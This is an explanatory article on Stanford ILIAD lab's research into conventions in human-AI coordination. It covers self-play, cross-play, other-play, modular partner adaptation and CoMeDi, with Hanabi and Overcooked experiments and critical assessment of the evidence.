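# Stanford ILIAD Lab's research on human-AI coordination and conventions

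## What a convention is, and why agents trained together fail with new partners

The Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD) is computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh's research group at Stanford University. It works on algorithms for robots and other AI agents that have to coordinate with people, compete with them or influence them. Some of this work concerns conventions, the arbitrary shared habits a team uses to coordinate, and the trouble they cause when an agent meets a partner it has never trained with. Most of the work on conventions is in three papers from 2021 and 2023. In one, the agent learns a new partner's convention quickly; in another, it prepares for many conventions in advance; and in the third, a person tells it in words which convention to use.

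### A problem with two right answers

Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor will pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. If one steps right and the other left, they collide. Nothing about the corridor favours either side, so neither person can work out which way to step by reasoning alone, because the best choice depends on what the other will do.

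The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), defined a convention as a regularity in a group's behaviour that solves a coordination problem. Each person wants to follow the regularity provided that the others do, and would want to follow some rival regularity if the others followed that instead. By this definition, driving on the right is a convention but eating and sleeping are not, to use the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). People can follow a convention without explicitly agreeing to it, like the two men in David Hume's eighteenth-century example who row a boat in time. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

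A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner. If the partner always steps right, the best response is to step right too. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Both players stepping right is an equilibrium, and so is both stepping left. A team has a convention when it happens to have settled on one of several equally good ways to coordinate. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2019), Lerer and Peysakhovich describe this as, in effect, choosing an equilibrium.

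### How a perfect score produces a poor partner

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partner it learned alongside. Suppose that one copy steps right with probability p and the other with probability q, and that passing scores 1 and colliding scores 0. Their expected score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Both copies start out choosing almost at random, with an expected score of about one half. If the random starting values tilt them slightly to the right, say to p = q = 0.52, the score rises with q at a rate of 2p − 1 = 0.04, so the learning algorithm raises q. A higher q increases the gain from raising p, and vice versa, so the pair ends at p = q = 1 with a perfect score. If the starting values had tilted them to the left, the pair would have ended at p = q = 0, also with a perfect score.

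When the trained agent meets a person who keeps left in a corridor, it scores 0 every time. More self-play cannot fix this, because the agent already gets the maximum score in training. It has also had little practice recovering from collisions, since its copies stopped colliding once they had settled on a side.

Researchers can expose this fault without human participants by using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If half the runs in the corridor end on the right and half on the left, the average score is 1 in self-play and one half in cross-play. Larger tasks contain many such choices. If a task has ten two-way choices that must all match, two agents from separate runs would agree on all ten in about one of every thousand pairings. Cross-play is one test of zero-shot coordination, which is coordinating with a new partner, or on a new task, without further training.

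Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, explain that the equilibria in such two-player games are interchangeable, so a player loses nothing by playing their part of one equilibrium while the opponent plays from another. An opponent's mistake also helps the player. In a game with a shared score, an unexpected move by the partner hurts both players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with an agent that counts on a person to choose the best joint outcome, worth 8 points, and gets 1 when the person chooses differently.

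### Hanabi, and the attempt to avoid arbitrary conventions

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, and the pair tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5.

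On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of the team's 8 hint tokens and identifies every card of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores one token. If a player plays a card that is not next in its stack, the team loses the card and one of its 3 lives. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when each player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it has lost all its lives. Some researchers let a team keep its points in that case, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

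A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs. Good players therefore rely on conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning. Bard and colleagues found that one of their agents used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used colours to indicate which card to play. The agents in their two-player test scored 20 or more in self-play but did far worse when paired with one another, and some scored close to 0.

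Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. They explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and, if they pull the same one, score its value. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1. But strangers who choose among the nine at random match one time in nine on average, for an expected score of 0.11. They do much better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out without having met.

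Other-play finds that lever by changing the training objective. The designer first supplies the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers or exchanging the colours in Hanabi. Self-play maximizes the score J(π₁, π₂) of two policies π₁ and π₂, whereas other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the relabellings φ. A private code in which blue means "play your newest card" then scores poorly, because in most training games the partner uses another colour for that message.

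In Hanabi, agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and left the self-play average almost unchanged at 23.93. A further training task, in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable, raised the cross-play average to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. These averages include games in which the players ran out of lives but kept their points, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. Both averages would be much lower under the published rules. The self-play bot did badly with people even though it had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed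 from it only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a training run. A good cross-play score between runs of one method is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) continues work on the cross-play test, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) continues work on the other-play method.

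### Overcooked, and the use of human data or varied partners

The other standard test is Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At each timestep, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Two cooks cannot stand on the same square, so in a tight kitchen they have to coordinate their routes as well as their jobs. Researchers still use the game. In the study for *CooT* (2025), participants played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

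One kitchen, Coordination Ring, is a loop around a central counter and recreates the corridor problem. Cooks can circulate clockwise or counterclockwise, and either works if both go the same way. Carroll and colleagues observed that their self-play agents usually counted on only one direction for each part of the job. People had no such fixed preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

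To fix this, they fitted a model to imitate people, using recordings of about 16 human games per kitchen, and trained an agent to work with that model. In a study with 60 people, this agent outscored the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Lerer and Peysakhovich had used such data more directly, adding a small sample of a group's behaviour to self-play so that training would reach the convention the group already had.

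Recording people is expensive, so in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with varied artificial partners instead. They ran self-play 32 times from different random seeds, kept snapshots of each agent from the start, middle and end of its training, and trained a new agent as the best response to this pool. Using different seeds gave the pool a range of conventions, and the snapshots added different levels of skill. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than the other agents tested, including one trained with a model of human play, and participants preferred it.

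Such a pool still includes only partners who try to get the highest score, at varying levels of skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person who preferred tomato soup was paired with an agent trained by this method. The agent ignored the preference and put onions in the person's soup, which made it worthless.

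### The lab's route from words to actions

Stanford's work on conventions drew on language. In *The Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Interaction*, an invited talk at a 2021 workshop on cooperative AI, Sadigh described conventions as norms or equilibria that people build through repeated interaction. The talk began with linguistic conventions and extended the idea to actions. Many words could name the same thing, and many moves could signal the same intention. In both cases, partners settle on one through their shared history.

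*Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon, Sadigh and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2020) studies conventions in language. Its example is a patient who first asks a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle in the bathroom, and after a week asks for the "back meds". In the experiment, a person and a model were given the same four similar photographs. The person described one, the model guessed which, and both then learned the right answer. The person described each photograph six times.

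The model was an image-captioning network. After every guess, the algorithm adjusted the network's weights slightly to make the person's phrase more probable for the right photograph and less probable for the other three. Regularization, an extra term in the training objective, kept the model's captions for unrelated pictures close to the originals, preserving its ordinary English while it learned one person's habits. With 57 human partners, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

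A version that never adapted stayed just above chance on the same descriptions. The comparison is imperfect because Hawkins and colleagues tested the fixed version afterwards on recorded messages, and people talking to it live might have changed their wording to suit it.

Actions have no ready-made vocabulary, so an agent needs another way to describe what its partner is doing. *Learning and Influencing Interactions*, Stanford ILIAD's overview of this research, describes conventions as compact representations that capture the core of an interaction. This is a looser use of the word than Lewis's, since a compact summary of a partner need not record a choice among equally good alternatives.

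Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, learned such a summary for a partner or opponent whose strategy changes between encounters. One network, the encoder, turns the record of the last encounter into a short list of numbers that represents the other player's next strategy. A second network uses those numbers to predict what will happen in the next encounter and what reward will follow, so the encoder learns to include information that helps with this prediction. The ego agent, which is the agent being trained, uses the numbers to choose its actions. Because training maximizes reward over many encounters, the ego agent also has an incentive to move the other player towards strategies that benefit it.

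The researchers tested this in air hockey, with a robot defending against a second robot that always aimed away from the spot of the last block. Their robot blocked 91% of the final 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard learning algorithm that had no model of the opponent. The evidence with people is limited to one expert, who took 40 shots at each of two robots. The new method blocked 29 and the standard one blocked 18. This test used a reduced version of the new method, trained without considering its influence on later encounters. The full version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when a human shot imperfectly. Pandemic restrictions on lab access prevented a planned study with ten or more participants.

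If a partner's changes of strategy are so hard to track, an agent might do better to stop them. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, added a stability reward that penalizes the distance between the partner's predicted strategies in successive encounters. The agent maximizes

(1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward,

with β set to 0.5. Once the partner has settled, the agent only has to find a best response to a single strategy. Wang and colleagues describe this as a way of breaking the tie between equally good strategies, and so of forming a convention.

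In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a fast car has to pass a slow one repeatedly on a three-lane road with an obstacle ahead in the centre lane. If the fast car moves left early enough, the slow driver keeps right the next time. Otherwise the slow driver cuts into whichever lane the fast car last used. Of the methods they compared, only theirs learned to avoid every collision, by always passing early on the left. However, the slow driver followed a rule the researchers had written, which guaranteed that a stable strategy existed. They leave open how a robot should stabilize the behaviour of a person, who adapts in more complicated ways.

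## Separating the rules of a task from a partner's conventions

An agent can try to learn its partner's behaviour quickly without trying to change it. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that much of what a player knows does not depend on the partner. A basketball player who joins a new team has to learn its hand signals but already knows how to dribble. An agent that stores these two kinds of knowledge separately has less to learn from each new partner.

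### How the model describes partners

A task consists of states, the actions open to each player, and a reward that the players share. In each state s, every action the partner could take has a value, which is the total reward the pair can expect if the partner takes that action and the ego agent responds as well as possible:

Qₛ(aₚ) = max over aₑ of Q(s, aₑ, aₚ),

where aₚ is the partner's action and aₑ the ego agent's. The paper defines the partner's convention as a function ρ that takes the state and these values and returns an action. This is broader than a choice among equally good options, since ρ also covers states where only one action is any good.

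The model makes two assumptions about ρ. If a state has the same values in two tasks, the partner acts the same way there in both. And the partner's choice in one state gives no information about their choices in other states.

The paper's example is a game with two contexts, A and B, and four arms to pull. Both players see the context, and each pulls an arm without seeing the other's choice. They score 1 if they pull the same good arm and 0 otherwise. In context A only arm 1 is good, so any sensible partner pulls it. In context B arms 2 and 4 are both good, and partners differ in which one they pull.

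Suppose half the training partners pull arm 2 in context B and half pull arm 4. The best response is always to pull the same arm as the partner. Averaged over partners, this response puts probability 1 on arm 1 in context A, and 0.5 each on arms 2 and 4 in context B. These averages summarize what the agent can know before meeting its next partner.

### One module for the task and one for each partner

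The agent's network has one task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate module for each partner. The task module reads the state and produces a probability g(a|s) for each action a, along with a list of numbers z that describes the state. The module for partner i receives only z and produces its own probabilities hᵢ(a|z). The agent's policy with partner i is the product of the two,

πᵢ(a|s) = g(a|s) × hᵢ(a|z) / Zᵢ,

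where dividing by Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that in context B the task module gives the four arms probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the partner module gives them 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The products are 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 0.4, gives a policy of 0, 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The partner module only needs to distinguish between arms 2 and 4, because the task module rules out the others.

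So far, nothing makes the modules divide the work this way. The task module could give every arm 0.25 in every context and leave each partner module to learn the whole game. The agent would still score perfectly with its training partners, but it would have to start again with a new one. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training objective, a form of regularization:

D(s) = Σₐ | g(a|s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s) |.

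The penalty is the total difference between the task module's probabilities and the agent's policy averaged over its n training partners. Once the agent has learned the best responses, a task module that gives every arm 0.25 has a penalty of 1.5 in context A and 1 in context B, while one that outputs the averages has no penalty. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

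For a new partner, the agent keeps the task module, adds a fresh partner module and continues training both. If the fresh module starts by treating all arms alike, the agent's expected score on its first try is 1 in context A and 0.5 in context B. Pulling arms at random would give an expected score of 0.25 in each.

Knowing the rules is not enough to raise that 0.5. Language models given a game's written rules have the same difficulty. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player can use a light to signal whether it has seen a cat or a dog. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, although a safe, lower-scoring option was available.

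For a new task, the researchers freeze the partner modules and retrain the task module with half of the old partners. They then test the agent with the other half, who have not yet played the new task with it, so only this coordination is zero-shot. In states that the new task leaves unchanged, the same z still works, so each partner module leads to the same choice as before.

### What the average preserves

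Lemma 1, the paper's theoretical result, supports storing the average best response across partners. If the ego agent's best responses are deterministic, this average is a sufficient statistic of their distribution across partners, which means it keeps all the information about how the best response varies from partner to partner.

This follows because a deterministic response is a single action in any one state, so the probability that a new partner calls for that action equals the action's average probability across partners. For example, if arms 2 and 4 each have an average probability of 0.5 in context B, then half of all partners call for arm 2 and half for arm 4.

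This fails when best responses can be random. If the best response to every partner in some state is to toss a coin between two actions, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, the same as in context B. But the agent has nothing to find out about its partner in this state, whereas in context B it has to find out which arm the partner pulls.

The lemma also applies to only one state at a time and concerns the average over the whole population of partners. The agent has to estimate that average from its training partners, and the researchers' sets of artificial partners had three to ten members.

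### How human pairs carried over their choices

Keeping a partner's module for a new task makes sense only if partners keep their conventions. To test whether people do, Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs play the arm-pulling game from separate rooms. The players saw each other's choices after each try and could not otherwise communicate. Each pair had five tries at three training contexts and then went straight to three test contexts.

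| Context | Good arms | Pairs that scored on their first try |
|---|---|---|
| Training A | 1 | 22 of 23 |
| Training B | 3 and 4 | 9 of 23 |
| Training C | 2 and 4 | 13 of 23 |
| Test A | 3 | 21 of 23 |
| Test B | 1 and 2 | 11 of 23 |
| Test C | 2 and 4 | 22 of 23 |

Choosing at random between two good arms would give 11 or 12 successes. The pairs did about that well in every ambiguous context except test C, which repeated training C. By their fifth try at training C, 22 pairs had settled on an arm, and 21 of them pulled it again on their first try at test C.

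This is good evidence that people repeat a successful choice when the same situation recurs immediately, but not that they extend a convention to new situations. The pairs' individual choices suggest that they did not. At the end of training, 20 pairs were choosing the lower-numbered good arm in both ambiguous contexts, or the higher-numbered one in both. If they had treated this as a rule, they would have known which arm to pull in test B. In only 6 of the 20 pairs did both partners pull that arm on the first try, and 5 would be expected by chance.

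### Experiments with artificial partners

The researchers compared their agent with three others. One used a single network for all partners. Another had a module for each partner but no penalty tying the task module to the average. The third used first-order MAML, a method that trains a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task in a few updates.

The arm-pulling experiments used eight arms and four contexts, and between one and four of the contexts had two good arms. In one version, the agent trained with 4 hand-written partners and then had to adapt to 4 others. In another, it trained with 10 partners produced by self-play and had to adapt to 10 others. The agent with the penalty generally adapted best, including to partners built from the choices of people in the researchers' study. With λ at 0.5, the task module's output closely matched the true averages. With λ at 0,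 it still came closer than the baselines did, so splitting the agent into modules helps even without the penalty.

In the block-placing task, two players reproduce a pattern on a two-by-two grid. One controls a red block and the other a blue one, and each correctly placed block earns 10 points. Only the red player, the ego agent, can see the pattern. The players alternate for six turns, so the red player can use its first move as a signal and put its block in the right place later. For example, one hand-written partner might read a red block at the top left as an instruction to put the blue block at the top right.

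The agent trained with 3 hand-written or 6 self-play partners and met 6 new ones of the same kind. It adapted better than the baselines whenever the penalty was on. The researchers then changed where the red block had to go but kept the blue player's goal the same. With its old partners, the agent did better on this new task than the modular agent without the penalty. It also did better when the researchers changed the unambiguous contexts in the arm-pulling game.

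The Hanabi experiment used a much smaller version of the game, with one colour instead of five, two cards per hand and a maximum score of 5. With a single colour, a colour hint points to every card and has no literal content. The agent trained with four self-play partners and had to adapt to four others. The paper again reports an improvement over the baselines. The researchers did not try a new task because they saw no straightforward way to change the game while keeping its symmetries.

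No person played live with the agent in any of these experiments. The hand-written partners kept their choices fixed while the agent learned, whereas people adapt too. In the human study, where both players could adjust, at least 22 of the 23 pairs had agreed on an arm by the fifth try in each ambiguous context.

The researchers also told the agent which partner and which task it was facing. In its summary of the work, the Stanford AI Lab compares this to a cooking robot that might know whether it is in the same kitchen, or with the same person, as before. The robot has no module yet for someone it has never met, so its first rounds with them are practice, and mistakes in a real kitchen can do more harm than mistakes in a game.

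### When one choice reveals others

The assumption that a partner's choices in different contexts are unrelated is harder to defend outside the arm-pulling game. Suppose a game has ten contexts with two good arms each, and every partner either always pulls the lower-numbered good arm or always pulls the higher-numbered one. A single try would reveal all ten choices. But the average best response still gives each good arm a probability of 0.5 in every context, which leaves out the link between the choices.

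The hand-written partners in the block task break the assumption. Each partner assigns a different position to each of the four possible signals, so an agent that knows three of the meanings could work out the fourth. A partner module is a neural network and may learn some of these links, but the penalty doesn't encourage this.

In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) trained an agent on recordings of pairs who already play well together, without giving it the reward. The method describes each partner by a short list of numbers, φ, and each state by a grid of numbers, G(s), with one column per action. Multiplying φ by G(s) gives each action a score, and actions with higher scores get higher probabilities. The same network predicts both players' moves.

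With a new partner, the agent leaves the part of the network that produces G(s) unchanged and adjusts φ to fit the moves the partner has made. Because φ is a short list that applies in every state, the partner's moves in a few states change the agent's predictions, and its own play, in all the others.

The researchers tested whether partners have this structure in an arm-pulling game with 1,000 states and ten arms, about three of them good in each state. They trained 16 partners by self-play and tried to describe each one with a list of numbers, varying the list's length. The error fell from 37.90 with three numbers per partner to 22.09 with four, and longer lists barely reduced it further. However, all 16 partners were trained with the same learning algorithm, which may account for some of the structure.

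Fifty people played Overcooked with five agents, including this one, in a kitchen called Counter Circuit, whose passages are too narrow for the cooks to pass each other. They played two 40-second games with each agent, and the agents adjusted to the person after each game. The new agent averaged 26 points in the second game, significantly more than any of the others. An agent with separate task and partner modules, based on the 2021 idea, stayed below 20.

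Each delivery earns 20 points, so 26 points is little more than one soup per game. The second-game scores also reflect anything participants had learned about each agent in the first game. This is also not a direct test of the 2021 method, because the modular agent learned by imitating about eight human pairs per kitchen, while the 2021 agent learned from reward through its own play.

### Measuring conventions in full games of Hanabi

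Two studies from autumn 2026 show what an agent would have to learn in the standard game. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculate how likely each played card is to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then subtract the actual failure rate. A positive gap means plays fail less often than expected from the literal information alone.

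For pairs of people, the predicted failure rate was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of 26.2 percentage points before rounding. The gap was 16.4 points for people playing with AI partners and −0.6 for pairs of rule-based AI agents. The last figure is weak evidence of what those agents' hints conveyed, because 82% of the cards they played were already certain to succeed, and for those cards the gap has to be zero.

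If the shuffle is fair and the player uses only what the game has shown them, a positive gap proves that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. It does not prove that the two players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards can also produce a positive gap. In one simulation, pairing such a partner with a program that plays the newest card the last hint pointed to gave a gap of 15.5 points.

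The size of the gap depended heavily on the AI partner. It was 24.1 and 20.2 points when people worked with the two agents that choose hints according to what they want the person to do, but only 6.2 points with an agent that does not reason about intentions.

People did worst when they played a card that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 84% of the time with AI partners, compared with a predicted 72%. They failed 22% of the time in human pairs, compared with a predicted 69%. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the human pairs came from an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions.

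*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) looks for the situations where the gap arises. It compares the human pairs with agents trained by off-belief learning at five levels. Agents at the first level learn to read their partner's past moves only for their literal content, and agents at each later level learn to read them as if an agent one level below had made them. The gap rises from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

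Three quarters of the level-5 gap comes from cards that a player plays immediately after a colour hint points to them. Based on the literal information alone, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. Roughly, the agents have adopted one rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. The rule applies across many hands and stages of the game, so an agent that treated each state separately would have to learn it again in each one.

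People had almost the same gap as level 5 on these plays. People and the level-5 agents differed most on what experienced players call a finesse, where a player hints at one card to get their partner to play another. When people played a card that had received no hints, right after a colour hint about a different card, the predicted failure rate was 69.6% and the actual rate was 5.7%. The level-5 agents rarely made such plays, and when they did, they did little better than the literal prediction.

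Conventions can also substitute for one another. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and the agents made many of the blocked plays later. Blocking eight of the most important types of play together lowered the average score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 when each was blocked separately.

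They also trained a network to imitate people from 1,700 recorded games. Paired with a level-5 agent, the imitation used colour hints about as well as level 5 did, but its gap on plays after a colour hint to another card was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. A network trained on many more games might learn this convention. An agent that does well with an imitation like this one may never have encountered the convention that most distinguishes human players from the trained agents.

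## Training an agent on many different conventions

An agent handles conventions best when it has trained on them. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore generate a varied set of conventions in simulation, without human data, and train one agent on all of them before it works with new partners. Their algorithm is called CoMeDi ("Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity"). They use "convention" for any pair of policies that a team plays, even if no equally good alternative exists.

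### When two conventions really differ

Many earlier methods measure variety by comparing actions. ADAP, the example Sarkar and colleagues use, favours sets of policies that choose different actions in the same states. Policies can do this without differing in a way that affects coordination. Suppose that in two kitchen teams one cook fetches onions while the other serves, but the cooks take different routes. If the teams swap a cook, they can still deliver the soup. ADAP treats the two conventions as different, although an agent that can play with one team can play with the other.

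Cross-play between separately trained teams tests compatibility directly. Suppose an agent knows a set D of conventions and uses whichever one scores highest with each partner. Adding a new convention π raises its expected score by at least

p(π) × [J(π, π) − max over π* in D of J(π, π*)],

where J is a pair's average score and p(π) is the probability of meeting a partner who uses π. The bracket is the new convention's score with itself minus the best score that any existing convention gets with it. Nobody knows p(π) in advance, so the algorithm leaves it out and maximizes the bracket. As a result, a convention that no person would ever use can count as much as a common one.

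The game Blind Bandits shows the advantage of this measure. Two players each make k moves, left or right, without seeing the other's moves. They score S if player 1's first move and player 2's last move are both left, whatever happens in between. They score G only if player 1 starts with right, player 2 ends with right and every other move is left. Any other combination of moves scores 0.

Ordinary self-play tends to find S. With k = 3, as in the experiment, two players moving at random score S a quarter of the time and G once in 64 games. At the start of training, player 1's expected score is S/2 after opening with left and G/32 after opening with right, so learning favours S unless G is more than 16 times as large. Rewarding policies for acting differently doesn't help much, because they can vary the middle moves and still score S. When the researchers trained two policies with ADAP, both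 almost always ended at S.

CoMeDi trains its first convention by self-play, which leads to S. It trains the second to maximize its self-play score minus its cross-play score with the first. Another S convention would score S with itself and S with the first, for a total of S − S = 0. The G convention scores G with itself and 0 with the first, for a total of G. Over ten runs, the second convention consistently ended at G.

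### Handshakes and mixed-play

When players can see each other, a policy can get a low cross-play score more easily by detecting an unfamiliar partner and then refusing to cooperate. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal used to detect partners a handshake. For example, a cook might start by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner who follows the same convention picks it up, and the two go on to make soup. If the plate stays where it is, the cook does nothing for the rest of the game. The handshake has almost no effect on the self-play score but ruins the cross-play score, even if both conventions make soup the same way.

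Mixed-play makes this signal unreliable. Until a random moment in the game, the algorithm randomly chooses whether each player's next move follows the new convention or an old one, and no points count. After that, both players follow the new convention and points count. A game in which nobody picked up the plate can therefore turn into ordinary self-play without notice, and a cook who has stopped cooperating loses points.

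The loss for a new convention π has three terms:

L(π) = −J(π, π) + α J(π, π*) − β J_M(π, π*).

Here π* is the earlier convention most compatible with π, J_M is the mixed-play score, and α and β are weights. Lowering the loss raises the self-play and mixed-play scores and lowers the cross-play score. The algorithm adds conventions one at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

The researchers tested different values of the mixed-play weight, β, in Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spots, and on each of two turns both must move one or two spots left or right. They gain a point for landing on the same spot and otherwise lose a fifth of a point for each spot between them. Stepping off the line ends the game with a larger penalty. A perfect game scores 2. The table describes the second convention CoMeDi found at each weight.

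| β | Self-play score | Cross-play score with the first convention | Cross-play games ending off the beam | Perfect cross-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, players sometimes stepped off the beam when paired with an unfamiliar partner. With a mixed-play weight of 1.0, the second convention copied the first in 24% of games. At 0.5, neither problem occurred, and the second convention complemented the first. The first convention scored 1.368 with a hand-written partner that broke ties by moving right, but 0.384 with one that broke them by moving left. The second scored 0.128 with the partner that moved right and 1.384 with the one that moved left.

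LIPO and ADVERSITY, two other methods from the same period, also look for conventions with low cross-play scores. LIPO has no protection against handshakes, so it resembles CoMeDi with β set to 0. ADVERSITY, designed for Hanabi, takes what a player has seen in a cross-play game and constructs a self-play game that would have looked the same, so the player cannot tell which kind of game it is in. This depends on hidden information, which Overcooked lacks because both cooks see the whole kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues recommend ADVERSITY for games about inferring hidden information and CoMeDi for tasks where a team has to divide up work.

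Mixed-play has a weakness too, because it assumes that repeating a handshake lowers the score. If players can signal without losing points, they can repeat the handshake at every step, even after the switch to self-play, and still recognize strangers.

### The study with people

For each of two Overcooked kitchens, the researchers generated eight conventions and trained a single network on them. The network learns to score well with itself while imitating the self-play moves of each convention. Unlike the lab's 2021 agent, it has no separate module for each partner. The researchers built two comparison agents in the same way, one from conventions trained without mixed-play and one from conventions generated by ADAP. They trained a fourth agent with self-play alone.

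Twenty-five online participants played two 40-second games with each agent in each kitchen. The order of the agents was random, but everyone played in Cramped Room before Coordination Ring. The scores are the average number of soups per game.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

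CoMeDi's lead over each of the other agents was statistically significant in both kitchens. The paper also reports that it surpassed human-level performance in Coordination Ring, where the human benchmark was 3.25. That figure comes from one expert who played in person with eight other people, after they had played with all the AI agents. CoMeDi outscored this expert (p = 0.045), but one expert is too small a sample to represent human partners in general.

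The researchers trained a classifier to match moments in the CoMeDi agent's games to its eight conventions, to see which ones people used. In Coordination Ring, 20 participants mainly followed convention 1, three followed convention 8 and two followed convention 3. In Cramped Room, 16 mainly followed convention 5, eight followed convention 2 and one followed convention 6. The classifier could assign fewer than half of the moments to a convention with more than 50% confidence, and the agent's own moves may have influenced what people did.

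Convention 1 is the one CoMeDi learns by ordinary self-play. Most participants in Coordination Ring therefore leaned towards a convention that self-play can find, but the self-play agent still scored lowest there. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that CoMeDi succeeded partly because it copes better when people depart from a convention.

The quality of the training conventions may also have mattered. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi's eight conventions averaged between 4.92 and 5.99 soups in self-play, compared with 2.75 to 4.56 for those trained without mixed-play and 0 to 4.97 for ADAP's. The CoMeDi agent therefore had both better players to imitate and a different mix of conventions, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

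The agent has no memory, so it can abandon a convention it has established with someone. One participant wrote that "you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while". The agent also imitates only games in which both players follow the same convention. In Cramped Room, an agent holding an onion might wait for the person to fetch a plate and keep waiting if the person didn't.

CoMeDi's results with simulated partners were weak in some other kitchens. In Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, CoMeDi averaged 0.37 soups with one unfamiliar partner, compared with 1.44 for an agent trained with a model of human play. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone, CoMeDi averaged 2.94 with another partner, compared with 4.52 for the self-play agent.

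### Whether Overcooked tests conventions

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most coordination failures in Overcooked happen because agents meet situations they never saw in training, and have little to do with conventions. Two agents may have the same plan but move or time their actions slightly differently, which puts each of them in unfamiliar situations.

They tested this by starting self-play games from states collected in games between separately trained agents, which had no chance to develop a shared convention. In Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8. In Cramped Room, ordinary self-play agents already had almost no gap, averaging 259 with themselves and 257 with one another. But Sarkar and colleagues' four agents got clearly different scores with people in that kitchen, which suggests that the scores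 in their study depended on more than knowledge of conventions.

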